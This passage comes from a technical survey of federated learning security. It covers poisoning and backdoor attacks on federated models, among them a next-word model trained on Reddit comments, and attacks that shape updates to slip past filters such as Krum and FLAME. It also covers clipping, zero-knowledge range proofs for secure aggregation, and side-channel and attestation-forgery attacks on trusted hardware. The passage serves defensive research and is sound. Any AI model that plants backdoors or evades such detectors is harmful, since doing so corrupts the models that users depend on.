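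Later attacks need only small updates, so the limit restrains them less. The rare-embedding attack changes only the parameters that represent unusual words, and it reached almost its full strength under the tightest limit that preserved normal accuracy. On FEMNIST, the backdoor in *FTA* eventually worked more than 98% of the time despite clipping.

Training by honest clients gradually erases many backdoors once the attacker leaves. Zhang and colleagues slowed the erasure by avoiding the parameters that had changed most in the previous round, so honest clients rarely overwrote the attacker's changes. All the experiments used clipping, at the tightest limit that did not disturb training.

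In the largest test, 100 clients per round trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit comments. One attacker took part in 150 rounds and contributed one in every 2,000 updates overall. After it left, the backdoor kept working at least half the time for 154 rounds, compared with 56 for an ordinary backdoor. In another test, noise reduced how long the backdoor lasted from 70 rounds to 41. A detector that examined individual updates for abnormal patterns didn't prevent the backdoor, because the attacker had trained on plausible text and images.

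### Small pushes in one direction

Attackers can also ruin a model trained with clipped updates by pushing it in the same direction every round. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024; CVPR 2025) describes an attack in which fake clients decide at random whether to raise or lower each parameter, then keep to that choice throughout training. Earlier attacks often changed direction between rounds, so their effects partly cancelled. This attack needs no information about honest clients or the server's defence.

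The tests used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fakes, so about one in six clients per round was fake. The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* gives training lengths of 6,000 to 10,000 rounds and sets the clipping limit to the average honest length. On handwritten digits, where random guessing gives 90% errors, the error rates were:

| Defence | No attack | Attack |
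|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 90.0% |
| Clipping | 2.3% | 90.3% |
| Median | 4.7% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 88.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 75.3% |

Across all five datasets, clipped models ended with error rates of 71% to 96%. The best result for any defence was FLAME's 28% error rate on shopping records. FLAME clips updates and also groups them by direction, discarding the outlying groups.

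To detect its own attack, the team then built a detector that counted how often each client's parameter changes switched direction. It found the fake clients until they began to switch about 8% of their directions at random. A system that trains on phones would struggle to use such a detector anyway, because most phones don't return often enough for the server to build a history.

This attack depends on a large share of fake clients, and it weakened as Xie and colleagues reduced that share towards 1%. They argue that an attacker can easily create fakes by simulating Android phones on a laptop. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators can keep fakes out, and Google tries to do this by checking that each phone runs genuine software. An app with 100,000 users and no such check is much more exposed, since 20,000 simulated phones would give an attacker the same share as in these tests.

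### Comparing the evidence on clipping

The formula $Tf\tau$ helps to explain why these studies reach such different conclusions. It gives the furthest that the attackers could have moved each model, measured in multiples of the clipping limit:

| Study | Goal | Attackers per round | Rounds attacked | Furthest movement | Result with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Backdoor | 1 in 30 | All | $0.03\tau$ per round | Stopped by the tightest limit |
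| Wang and colleagues | Rare-input backdoor | 1 in 10 | Every tenth | $0.01\tau$ per round on average | Backdoor succeeded |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lasting backdoor | 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 | 40 to 150 | About $1.5\tau$ to $8\tau$ | Backdoor outlasted the attack |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Lower accuracy | 1 in 1,000 on average | 5,000 | $5\tau$ | Under 5 points lost |
| Xie and colleagues | Lower accuracy | 1 in 6 | 6,000 to 10,000 | $1{,}000\tau$ to $1{,}700\tau$ | Model ruined |

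A total movement of around $5\tau$ reduced a model's accuracy by only a few points in one study but was enough to plant a lasting backdoor in another, though the comparison is rough because the models and limits differ. Clipping protects a model's general accuracy well as long as attackers are rare, but it protects much less well against backdoors, which take so little movement to plant.

Clipping also cannot identify malicious updates, because an honest client with unusual data may send a longer update than an attacker does.

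### Attacks of 2026 on filters

Recent attacks target the checks meant to detect malicious updates. The attack in *Bypassing Krum* (2026) shapes its updates during training so that Krum and Multi-Krum will select them. It uses three malicious clients per round, which is within the number that Krum is supposed to tolerate. The paper compares Krum and Multi-Krum with plain averaging but doesn't test clipping by the server.

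*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack that exploits the noise clients add for differential privacy. If malicious clients add this noise honestly, it hides their updates from filters but weakens the backdoor, while leaving it out keeps the backdoor strong but makes it easy to detect. In the new attack, they instead add noise that cancels when the server combines their updates, much as SecAgg's pairwise masks do. Each malicious update then looks like an ordinary noisy one, but the sum contains the full backdoor.

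The backdoor worked 90.3% of the time on average against six defences that inspect updates. In Li and colleagues' preliminary experiments, 20% of the 30 clients in each round were malicious. The six defences included FLAME, which clips whole updates as one of its steps, but not clipping alone. The team also tried several countermeasures, but each made the model less accurate or weakened privacy.

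These results matter most for systems in which clients add their own noise. If a trusted server adds the noise after checking the updates, attackers can't use it to disguise poisoned updates.

### What to do with visible updates

An operator training a model across phones should clip every update, whatever other defenses it uses. Clipping takes little computation, and without it one phone can replace the model. Even with clipping, the operator has to keep the share of malicious clients small, because their influence grows in proportion to it. More elaborate filters may catch careless attackers, but the operator should check which honest clients they reject.

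For institutions, the cap is much weaker. One dishonest member of a ten-hospital group can move the model by $0.1\tau$ each round, or $10\tau$ in 100 rounds, which is more than the backdoors on Reddit comments needed. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely because institutions sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. Those practices should make attacks rarer, but they don't limit the damage if an intruder controls a member's training computer.

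Visible updates are more useful in such a group because the same known members return every round. The coordinator can compare each member's updates over time and, if a backdoor comes to light, look for the member that introduced it. But this requires storing individual updates, which gives an intruder more to steal. A coordinator that deletes updates as soon as it adds them up, as Google does, protects members' data better but can't investigate afterwards.

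## Limiting poisoned updates when the server cannot see them

With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total of the clients' updates each round and cannot tell what any client contributed. It therefore cannot use any defence that examines individual updates, but it can still use defences that work on the total or the new model, or that restrict who may take part.

| Defence | With secure aggregation |
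|---|---|
| Clipping each update on the server | Lost, but clients can clip their own |
| Median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum | Lost, unless the system adds much heavier cryptography |
| Comparing a client's updates across rounds | Lost |
| Tracing a backdoor to the client that sent it | Lost |
| Adding noise to the total | Unchanged |
| Testing the new model | Unchanged |
| Checking devices and limiting how often they take part | Unchanged |

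### Why clipping the total is not enough

The server can still clip the total, but this protects the model much less than clipping each update. Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, and the limit for each update is 1. Nine honest clients send 0.5 each, and an attacker sends −100.

If the server clips each update to the limit of 1 before adding them, the attacker's −100 becomes −1. The total is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, and the average is 0.35. If the server sees only the total, it receives 4.5 − 100 = −95.5. Ten updates within the limit can't add up to more than 10 in either direction, so the server clips the total to −10. The average is then −1, which moves the model in the attacker's direction by the most the limit allows.

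When each update is clipped individually, the attacker can choose any average between 0.35 and 0.55. When only the total is clipped, it can choose any average between −1 and 1, as if it controlled all ten clients. A tighter limit on the total slows both the attacker and honest training, but the attacker still chooses the direction.

### Clients that clip their own updates

Clients can clip their updates before they mask them, as Google's phones already do for differential privacy. This works against an attacker who can only feed false data to the genuine app, because the app clips the resulting update like any other. An attacker who controls the software can skip the clipping, and the mask then prevents the server from telling an update of length 1,000 from one of length 1.

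The modulus doesn't enforce a limit either, because it has to leave room for the whole cohort's sum, and one client can use all of that room. In the earlier example with three phones, entries ranged from −100 to 100 and the modulus was 601. Each phone adds 100 to its entry, so an honest phone submits at most 200. Suppose two honest phones hold −37 and 12 and submit 63 and 112, while a malicious phone submits 380. The server receives a total of 555, subtracts 300 for the three offsets and gets 255. The malicious phone has contributed 280, almost three times the intended maximum of 100.

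The excess is far larger in a real cohort. With the modulus that Xu and colleagues use, 6,500 phones and 6.4 million parameters, a single phone could make the total about 31 times as long as 6,500 properly clipped updates could make it. The server would detect such a total, but it could only discard the round and couldn't identify which phone to exclude.

Hidden updates also make it harder to choose the limit. In *RoFL* (2021), Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues propose that clients openly report the lengths of their updates. The server then sets the limit at 1.5 times the median, which a minority of dishonest clients can't move far. In their tests on handwritten digits, this limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 during training. They think revealing the lengths reduces privacy only marginally.

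Google has tried a method that reveals less. Each phone reports only whether its update is shorter than a trial limit, and the server adjusts the limit until about half of the updates are shorter. Xu and colleagues found that a fixed limit worked as well or slightly better. With the adjustable limit, a German keyboard model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. They therefore use a fixed limit when they train with secure aggregation.

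### Proving that a hidden update is within the limit

To enforce the limit, the server can require each client to attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is short enough. These proofs build on commitments. A commitment is a number that a client publishes to fix a value without revealing it. In a common scheme, the client commits to the value $v$ by drawing a random number $r$ and publishing

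$$g^v h^r$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public. The random $r$ hides the value. The client can't later claim a different value, as long as nobody knows which power of $g$ gives $h$.

Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. For example, with $g = 2$ and $h = 3$ modulo 23, the commitment to 5 with $r = 4$ is 16, and the commitment to 4 with $r = 3$ is 18. Their product is 12 modulo 23, which is also the commitment to $5 + 4 = 9$ with $r = 4 + 3 = 7$.

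The client then has to give a range proof, which shows that a committed number $x$ lies between $-B$ and $B$. One method uses the fact that an integer is the sum of four squares exactly when it isn't negative. The client finds four integers whose squares add up to $B^2 - x^2$, commits to them, and proves that the committed values satisfy this relation. If $B = 5$ and $x = 3$, the squares must add up to 16, so the client can use the integers 4, 0, 0 and 0. If $x = 6$, the squares would have to add up to −11, which is impossible.

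A limit on each parameter differs from a limit on the update's length. If each of 262,144 parameters can be as large as 0.01, the update's length can reach 5.12, because the maximum length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Such a limit also rejects honest updates that have a few large entries but a small length. To enforce ordinary norm clipping, the client instead proves that the squares of all its entries add up to at most $B^2$. For the update (3, 4) and a limit of 6, the remainder is 36 − 25 = 11, which can be written as the sum of four squares, 9 + 1 + 1 + 0, and so cannot be negative.

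The length proof still needs some limit on each entry, because these calculations also wrap around. Modulo 101, the squares of the entries in the update (10, 1) add up to 101, which counts as zero. A cheating client could pick huge entries whose squares wrap around to a small number. The client therefore also proves that every entry is small enough to rule this out. This check can be rough, because the moduli in real systems have about 250 bits.

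### Tying the proof to the masked update

A client could commit to a harmless update, prove its norm is small, and then mask a different one. So the proof must also cover the vector the server adds up.

RoFL uses the commitments as the masked update, and the random number $r$ in each commitment is the client's mask. Multiplying all the clients' commitments gives a commitment to the summed update. The server obtains the total mask in the usual unmasking stage and removes it, which leaves $g$ raised to the power of the sum. The server then searches for the exponent, which is normally infeasible but works here because the sums are small.

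Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, keep ordinary masked vectors. The client commits to its update $x$ and its combined mask $k$, and proves that the masked vector $y$ equals $x + k$. Proving this separately for every entry would take too much computation, so the proof uses a random number $\rho$ to combine all entries into one equation:

$$y_1 + \rho y_2 + \rho^2 y_3 + \dots = (x_1 + k_1) + \rho (x_2 + k_2) + \rho^2 (x_3 + k_3) + \dots$$

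If any entry is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ. The client can't choose a $\rho$ that makes them match, because it has to compute $\rho$ from a hash of its commitments.

The masks must also cancel across the cohort. In ACORN, the clients prove together that their committed masks add up to the total mask that the server removes. This avoids requiring each client to prove that it generated its masks correctly, which would have to cover every step of the pseudorandom generator.

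### What the proofs require in practice

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows the widest range of checks. The server can publish any test that examines one update at a time and can be written as additions and multiplications. Each client splits its update and a proof that it passes into shares for all the other clients, who check the proof together. The shares contain enough redundancy for the server to correct a limited number of false answers from dishonest checkers. The clients then add up only their shares of the updates that passed.

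With 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a digit classifier in 2.4 seconds per round and matched the accuracy of training without an attack. But traffic grows with the square of the number of clients. Bell and colleagues put it at 94 MB per client for 100 clients and 10,000 parameters, and extrapolate to 240 GB for 1,000 clients and 262,000 parameters. EIFFeL is therefore an option for small groups of clients training small models, but not for phones.

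Ma, Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, use a committee of 512 clients, called decryptors as in Flamingo and Willow. A round works as follows:

1. Each client encrypts its update with a short key and splits the key into shares for the decryptors. It attaches proofs that the update is within the limits and that the encryption and the shares are correct.
2. The server discards clients whose proofs fail and forwards the other clients' encrypted shares. A decryptor that receives a bad share sends the server evidence, which the server can check before it removes the client responsible.
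3. The decryptors add up their shares from the remaining clients. The server corrects any false totals, rebuilds the sum of the keys and decrypts the sum of the updates.

The published figures for the three systems with the lower traffic are:

| | RoFL | ACORN-detect | Armadillo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 262,000 | 262,000 | 16,000 |
| Clients | 48 in the training tests | 500 | Settings allow up to 5,000 |
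| Client computation | 157 s | 76 s | 15 s |
| Proofs and commitments | Nearly all of the upload | About 2 KB | About 43 KB |
| Total upload per client | 75 MB | 0.84 MB | 0.66 MB |
| Server computation | About 20 s per client | 143 s for all clients | About 15 ms per extra client |
| A cheating client can stop the round | Yes | Yes | No |

These times come from different machines, and ACORN's are for a limit on each parameter. In ACORN's training tests, proving a limit on the length of the whole update took only slightly longer. The differences in upload size are more reliable. RoFL sends separate commitments for every parameter, while ACORN packs about ten parameters into each large number it sends and commits to the whole vector at once.

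Lycklama and colleagues cut RoFL's client time from 154 to 9 seconds by checking only a random sample of parameters, which the server picks after the client has committed to all of them. If at least 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has a 1 in 100 million chance of missing them all. But an attacker who makes only a few parameters enormous would probably escape detection, and a few large changes can corrupt a model. Bell and colleagues raise this objection to *zPROBE*, which also checks a sample. Sampling also can't enforce a limit on an update's length, since one unchecked entry can make the sum of squares wrap around.

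Length proofs slow a round by a smaller proportion when clients have more training to do. In ACORN's tests, an image classifier with 273,000 parameters took 21 seconds per round with secure aggregation alone and 100 seconds with length proofs. A text model with 818,000 parameters took 285 and 520 seconds. The proofs increased traffic by at most 5%.

If ACORN's computation grows in proportion to model size, a laptop would need about half an hour per round for Google's largest keyboard model, which has 6.4 million parameters. Bell and colleagues found a Pixel 6 Pro about three times slower than their laptop, so a phone would need about an hour and a half. A charging phone could do this overnight, but many phones would drop out before they finished. Training fewer parameters would help. RoFL compressed the updates of its 273,000-parameter classifier to 40,000 numbers, which reduced accuracy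 from 85% to 82%.

### Excluding cheaters and guarding against the server

In RoFL and ACORN-detect, a client whose masks don't add up can force the server to abandon the round. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that an attacker could block training altogether by doing this repeatedly. EIFFeL and Armadillo instead remove that client and continue the round.

ACORN-robust, a second version of ACORN, also removes cheaters. Neighbouring clients commit to the masks they share, which lets the server find pairs that disagree, but this takes extra exchanges. Ma and colleagues calculate that ACORN-robust would usually need 9 to 13 exchanges for 1,000 clients, compared with three in Armadillo. They estimated ACORN-robust's computation because nobody had implemented it.

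It is less clear whether these proofs are compatible with protection against a malicious server. In the usual security argument, described earlier, masked updates are produced first and the masks are adjusted later, once it is known which clients remain. This adjustment is impossible if clients have already committed to their masks. Ma and colleagues therefore dispute the claims that RoFL and ACORN-detect keep updates private from a malicious server, and say that neither paper contains a formal proof. Bell and colleagues say that the full version of their ACORN paper contains one. Armadillo doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes an honest-but-curious server. EIFFeL avoids the problem by splitting whole updates into shares, which is also why it needs so much traffic.

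### Comparing the sums of small groups

Without proofs, the server can still look for suspicious groups of clients. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides each cohort into random groups and compares the groups' sums. Neither the clients nor the server knows who is in which group. Otherwise, colluding attackers could spread themselves evenly and adjust their updates so that no group stood out.

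The server sees only the leading digits of each group's sum. Suppose four groups have totals of 12, 9, 15 and 700 for one parameter, and the server sees only how many times 64 fits into each total. It sees 0, 0, 0 and 10, and leaves out the fourth group. In tests on small photographs, this usually reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero when attackers were rare.

This method reduces privacy and discards some honest data. If 1,000 clients form 20 groups of 50, the server learns something about sums over 50 clients instead of 1,000. SAFELearning is designed to reveal no more digits than the finished model would, but smaller groups still mean that each client's update is combined with fewer others. The server also discards up to 49 honest updates for each attacker it catches. A system that already splits its cohorts to save computation, as Google's did in 2019, could compare the sums without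 further loss of privacy.

Comparing groups relies on attackers having to send unusually large updates, even if they attack in many rounds. But Lycklama and colleagues found that a patient attacker could plant backdoors for rare inputs with updates that stayed within a clipping limit. Such updates would hardly change a group's total, so comparing groups can catch crude attacks but can't replace a limit on each client.

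### Keeping out fake and repeat clients

Operators can also restrict who takes part, which doesn't require seeing any updates. If only genuine software can join, it will clip its own updates, and an attacker can do little more than feed it false data. Google's keyboard team relies on the attestation tokens described earlier to keep out botnets. A token can show that the app is genuine, but not that a person typed the text.

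Limiting how often a phone can participate reduces the damage from poisoning, because an attacker's influence grows with every round it joins. Google's phone software does this with a timer that was added for differential privacy. With a 24-hour timer, phones training a Spanish keyboard model waited at least 313 rounds between turns, so each could take part at most seven times in 2,000 rounds. With 6,500 phones per round and a clipping limit of $\tau$, a phone's seven updates could together move the model by only about $0.001\tau$. The smallest movement that planted a lasting backdoor in the previous section was about $1.5\tau$. Moving the model that far would take roughly 1,400 malicious phones, each taking part seven times, although the models differ too much for a precise comparison.

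Both the timer and the clipping run on the phone, so an attacker who gets modified software past the attestation check escapes both. The server can't easily make up for this by counting how often each phone takes part. According to Zhang and colleagues at Google, the tokens contain no device identifiers, and the server discards them before it adds up the updates. This protects users' anonymity but prevents the server from recognising a phone that returns too often. When the participants are institutions, the coordinator knows who they are and can count how often each one takes part, even if it can't read their updates.

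### Testing the combined model

Because the server sees the new model after each round, it can test it on its own data and return to an earlier version if accuracy falls. This works best against attacks that make the whole model worse. Lycklama and colleagues expect operators to notice such attacks eventually, because the model stops improving.

A backdoor is harder to find this way, because the operator would have to guess which inputs the attacker chose. SAFELearning adds that the server may not have suitable test data at all, which is often the reason for using federated learning. Even if a test reveals a backdoor, the server can't tell which client planted it.

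### Medians and votes on hidden updates

In principle, general-purpose secure computation can apply any rule for combining updates without revealing them. Lycklama and colleagues consider it too resource-intensive to be practical for rules that resist outliers. Finding a median would require comparing hidden values for every parameter, and Multi-Krum would require computing the distance between each pair of hidden updates. EIFFeL's proofs don't solve this, because they check one client at a time and these rules compare clients with one another.

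A majority vote is easier. In *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026), each device votes on whether each parameter should go up or down by sending only a plus or minus sign. The devices split their votes into shares, and a nearby server can determine which sign won in its group, but not by how much.

This works because a polynomial can turn a sum of votes into its sign. With three voters, the sum $s$ is −3, −1, 1 or 3, and

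$$f(s) = \frac{13s - s^3}{12}$$

gives −1 for the first two and 1 for the others. The devices can evaluate such a polynomial on their shares without revealing $s$. Larger groups generally need polynomials of higher degree, so the method suits many small groups better than one large cohort. It also requires most devices in each group to be honest. Joo and colleagues can correct false shares, but that doesn't stop a device from voting for a harmful change.

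| Rule | Can a system apply it to hidden updates? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Yes | One proof per client |
| Other checks on single updates | Yes, with EIFFeL | Traffic that grows with the square of the cohort |
| Majority vote on signs | Yes | Small groups with an honest majority |
| Median or trimmed mean | In principle | Secure comparisons for every parameter |
| Multi-Krum | In principle | Secure distances between all pairs of clients |

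*ByzSFL* (2025) also uses zero-knowledge proofs in aggregation that resists malicious clients. A second server or trusted hardware can limit the length of updates with much less computation, if clients accept the different trust assumptions.

### Whether this is a reason to leave out secure aggregation

Some researchers see the loss of these defences as an argument against secure aggregation. SAFELearning, for example, argues that secure aggregation makes poisoning easier. ACORN replies that limits on the length of updates protect models against many practical attacks, and that proofs can enforce these limits on hidden updates.

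Clipping is the most useful defence for phones, as the previous section explained. Lycklama and colleagues found that with a suitable limit on the size of updates, an attacker who controls the software gains little over one who only supplies false data. An operator who would only clip and add up visible updates therefore loses almost no protection by hiding them, provided the model is small enough for every client to prove that its update is within the limit. For models with millions of parameters, these proofs may take too long, and the operator then has to rely on attestation or choose another way to protect the updates.

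The argument against hiding updates is stronger for a group of ten hospitals. One dishonest hospital can do considerable damage while staying within the limit, and the coordinator could learn a lot by comparing each hospital's updates over many rounds. Hiding the updates prevents this comparison, and proofs can't make it possible again, but this matters only if the group would actually inspect the updates.

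Operators that go without secure aggregation have not cited poisoning as a reason, so it doesn't seem to have driven their choice. No deployed system is publicly known to use proofs of bounded updates for model training. Google's 2023 account of how it protects its keyboard's training doesn't list them, and the results for RoFL, EIFFeL, ACORN and Armadillo all come from research prototypes. Willow's proofs show that a client knows its encryption key, not that its update is bounded.

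## Replacing the protocol with trusted hardware, a second server or noise on each device

The protocols described so far hide updates from a single server that clients don't trust. An operator can avoid them by running the server's program on hardware that outsiders can check, splitting every update between two independent organisations, or having each device add enough noise to protect itself. Each approach changes whom clients must trust and how well the operator can limit malicious updates.

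### How hardware shows which program it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps a program's memory encrypted and isolated, even from the administrator of the machine. Older versions, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program in what engineers call an enclave. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine. A phone can't inspect a machine in a distant data centre, so it relies on a procedure called remote attestation:

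1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the fingerprint and the public key. The signing key comes from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The phone checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
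5. The phone encrypts its data with the public key, so only that program can read it.

A fingerprint is useful only if somebody has read the code behind it. The operator therefore has to publish source code that outsiders can compile to get the same fingerprint. The operator can also record each fingerprint in a public log that nobody can secretly change, so that it can't show auditors one program and run another.

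Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) describe Google's design for such a system in *Confidential Federated Computations*. They argue that the design protects clients as long as either the hardware works as promised or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. A flaw in the chip therefore exposes data only if someone with access to the machine exploits it.

### Meta's enclave for masks

Meta's Papaya uses an enclave only to remove masks. Moving data into an enclave is slow. Huba and colleagues estimate that 100 updates of 20 MB each would take about 0.65 seconds to transfer, and 1,000 updates about 6.5 seconds. Papaya avoids most of this by splitting the work:

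1. Each phone checks the enclave's attestation and agrees on an encrypted channel with it.
2. The phone expands a random 16-byte seed into a mask, adds the mask to its update and sends the result to the ordinary server.
3. It sends the seed to the enclave.
4. The server adds up the masked updates as they arrive.
5. Once enough have arrived, the enclave regenerates the masks and gives the server only their total, which the server subtracts.

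Suppose the three clients from the earlier example, who hold 5, 7 and 11, use the masks 6, 17 and 25. Modulo 32, the server receives 11, 24 and 4, which add up to 7. The enclave supplies the total mask, 16, and the server calculates 7 − 16 = −9, which is 23 modulo 32.

For 1,000 phones, only 16 KB of seeds enter the enclave and one 20 MB mask leaves it. The enclave still has to generate about 20 GB of masks from those seeds.

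Phones don't need any information about each other, so Papaya can train asynchronously. The fivefold speed-up described earlier comes from asynchronous training, not the enclave itself. In one test with a 4.3-fold speed-up, about half of the gain came from changing the model more often, and the rest from no longer discarding slow phones' updates.

Papaya doesn't make it easier to limit malicious updates. The server receives only masked vectors and the enclave receives only seeds, so neither can measure an update's length. As with SecAgg, phones have to clip their own updates. An enclave could clip them if it received whole updates, but that would mean importing all the data that Papaya is designed to keep out of it.

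### Google's system for training inside TEEs

Google went further in 2026 by moving the training itself into TEEs. In the system that Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe, phones upload encrypted training examples instead of updates. It works as follows:

1. Engineers write the training program and put it in an access policy, which lists the only programs that may process the data. They publish the policy in a public log.
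2. A key service, which itself runs in TEEs, creates the encryption keys. Each phone checks the service's attestation and confirms that the policy is in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its examples, attaches the policy and uploads them. It then has nothing more to do.
4. When enough uploads have arrived, the training program starts in a TEE. The key service releases the decryption keys only if the program's fingerprint matches the policy.
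5. This TEE shares out the work among other TEEs after checking their attestation. Google used 14 machines in its experiments.
6. The program releases only models to which it has added noise for differential privacy.

Federated learning originally meant that training data stayed on the phone. Google now defines it by whether clients control who may use their data and for what purpose, so a system that collects encrypted examples still qualifies. Collecting examples makes a hardware failure more serious, because an attacker who breaks Google's system can read what people typed, whereas one who breaks Papaya's enclave can recover updates. To limit the damage, the key service deletes its keys after a set time, such as 30 days, but Google enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

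The key service must also stop the operator from repeating a computation. If the operator could run the same round 100 times with fresh noise, it could average the results and reduce the noise to a tenth. The service therefore records each program's progress. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It can restart from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because it would then release the round 200 model again with different noise.

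This design protects against fake clients better than one in which each phone adds part of the noise. Fake clients can't weaken the noise by leaving out their share, because the attested program adds all of it. A real phone therefore keeps its full protection even if every other participant is fake.

### What Google gained, and why

Daly and colleagues report these results for keyboard models, all trained with 6,500 clients per round:

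| | Previous system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed, Japanese model | 8.5 million over 38 days of training | 17.8 million in about six days of collection |
| Most rounds that used one phone's data, English model at 5,000 rounds | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses, same model | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise needed for ρ = 0.232, as a multiple of the clipping limit | 9.54 | 5.16 |
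| Privacy loss ρ in a live test, English model | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time, English model | Two months | Three weeks |

The periods in the first row aren't comparable, because the six days don't include the training that followed. The number of phones is a better comparison. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point while the previous system trained the Japanese model. The server never gave 20.5 million of them any work, and another 6.5 million started but never finished. Uploading examples takes much less time than training, so phones rarely failed to finish uploading.

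The live test compared English models on groups of 3.5 million devices each. People typed about as fast with the new model and corrected about as many words. Its privacy loss ρ was a third of the production model's, but the more familiar ε fell by less than half, from about 8.3 to 4.7, under a standard conversion that allows a failure probability of one in ten billion.

Most of the privacy gain comes from collecting the data before training starts. The program can then use every phone's data once before it uses anyone's a second time. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 used per round, one pass takes about 1,800 rounds, which matches the gap in the table. Because each phone's data is used fewer times and at wider intervals, the same guarantee needs less noise. In the previous system, the server had to use whichever phones were idle and charging, so some returned much sooner than others.

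These gains therefore don't measure the overhead of secure aggregation. Daly and colleagues describe SecAgg and Willow as part of the previous system, but don't report whether the runs in this comparison used either. In 2023 Google used secure aggregation for only two of its reported keyboard language models, so the baseline may well not have used it. Turning off secure aggregation in the old system wouldn't have let the server choose when to use each phone's data. An operator that collected the same examples with no protection could schedule them just as freely, but the TEEs allow this without letting the operator read them.

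Model size is the main limit on training in trusted execution environments (TEEs). Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, and expects to need graphics processors (GPUs) for much larger ones. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon) reports that Google's production analyses in TEEs also run only on CPUs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that training language models entirely in a CPU's TEE took 8 to 9.2 times as long as training on GPUs. Only the newest GPUs have efficient TEEs.

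Ge's team instead ran most of the computation on unprotected GPUs and had a TEE recheck random samples of it, which added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time. A regulator can use these checks to confirm that a company added the noise it promised. But the GPUs process the data unencrypted, so the company can still see it, and the method can't replace secure aggregation.

### Clipping and checking inside the TEE

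A TEE that receives whole updates can clip each one before adding it, and phones can verify from the published code that it does. This clipping still applies when an attacker modifies a phone to skip its own. Because the TEE sees the updates, it doesn't need the slow zero-knowledge proofs required to enforce clipping on hidden updates.

Google's 2026 system restricts attackers even more, because phones upload examples instead of updates. The attested program computes every update from those examples, so an attacker can only upload false text and can't design a harmful update directly. A program in a TEE could also compare clients by applying a median or Multi-Krum to their updates, although attackers could read the published code to find out which rule they had to get past.

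False data can still do harm. In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, attackers who could only change their training data planted backdoors that got past clipping. Attestation doesn't prevent this because it covers Google's servers, not the phones. Eichner and colleagues explain that TEEs aren't widely available on phones and the code has to run inside apps that outsiders can't always inspect. As in the previous system, a phone running modified software could also exceed the limit on how often it takes part.

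If a backdoor is discovered, the operator can't read the uploads to find its source. It can search for suspicious examples only by running a program that the access policy already allowed when the phones uploaded their data.

### Attacks on the hardware in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have broken current TEEs in several ways. Side-channel attacks infer what a program is doing, without decrypting its memory, from signs such as timing or which parts of memory it uses. For example, if a program looks up each word in a table, the location of the lookup can reveal the word.

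In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) tested this on AMD's SEV-SNP. One target was code Google had deployed to find items that are common across many phones, such as popular websites. The code's memory use depended on people's data, which allowed a privacy attack. The team, several of whom work at Google, also showed that a malicious custom query could covertly send data out of a TEE at 497 kilobits per second. An independent relay between phones and servers makes such attacks harder because the attacker can't easily direct a chosen person's data to the machine it is watching.

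In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a similar attack on Intel's TDX. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokeniser looks up each piece of text in a table. A malicious host could reconstruct users' prompts by watching those lookups. The researchers tested three generations of Intel server processors, and all were vulnerable. They didn't test Google's training system, but any program that looks up words in an ordinary table could leak them in the same way.

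Programmers can prevent this by making every lookup touch memory in the same pattern, and the team built a tokeniser that does so with acceptable overhead. Manufacturers leave this work to programmers. In their notices on *TDXRay* (2026), Intel recommends changing the software inside the TEE, and AMD classifies the techniques as known and outside SEV-SNP's guarantees.

Other attacks forge the attestation itself. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for an unprotected program, and a phone would accept it. The team also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors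 with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks.

A remote intruder can't install such a device, but the operator of the data centre can. Chuang and colleagues suggest that clients check whether a machine is in a secure location. That works if the company running the federated learning rents machines from a cloud provider that clients trust, but not if it owns the data centre, as Google does.

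Shen and Qin showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) that attackers don't always need physical access. On EPYC Milan, AMD's first server chips with SEV-SNP, an attacker who controls the machine's software and firmware can extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The attacker can then forge a report for any firmware version, so a phone isn't protected by insisting on the latest one. A cautious verifier would have to reject this generation of chips. AMD replied that the second stage of the attack required no action because it depends on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. Shen and Qin don't show that Google uses affected machines.

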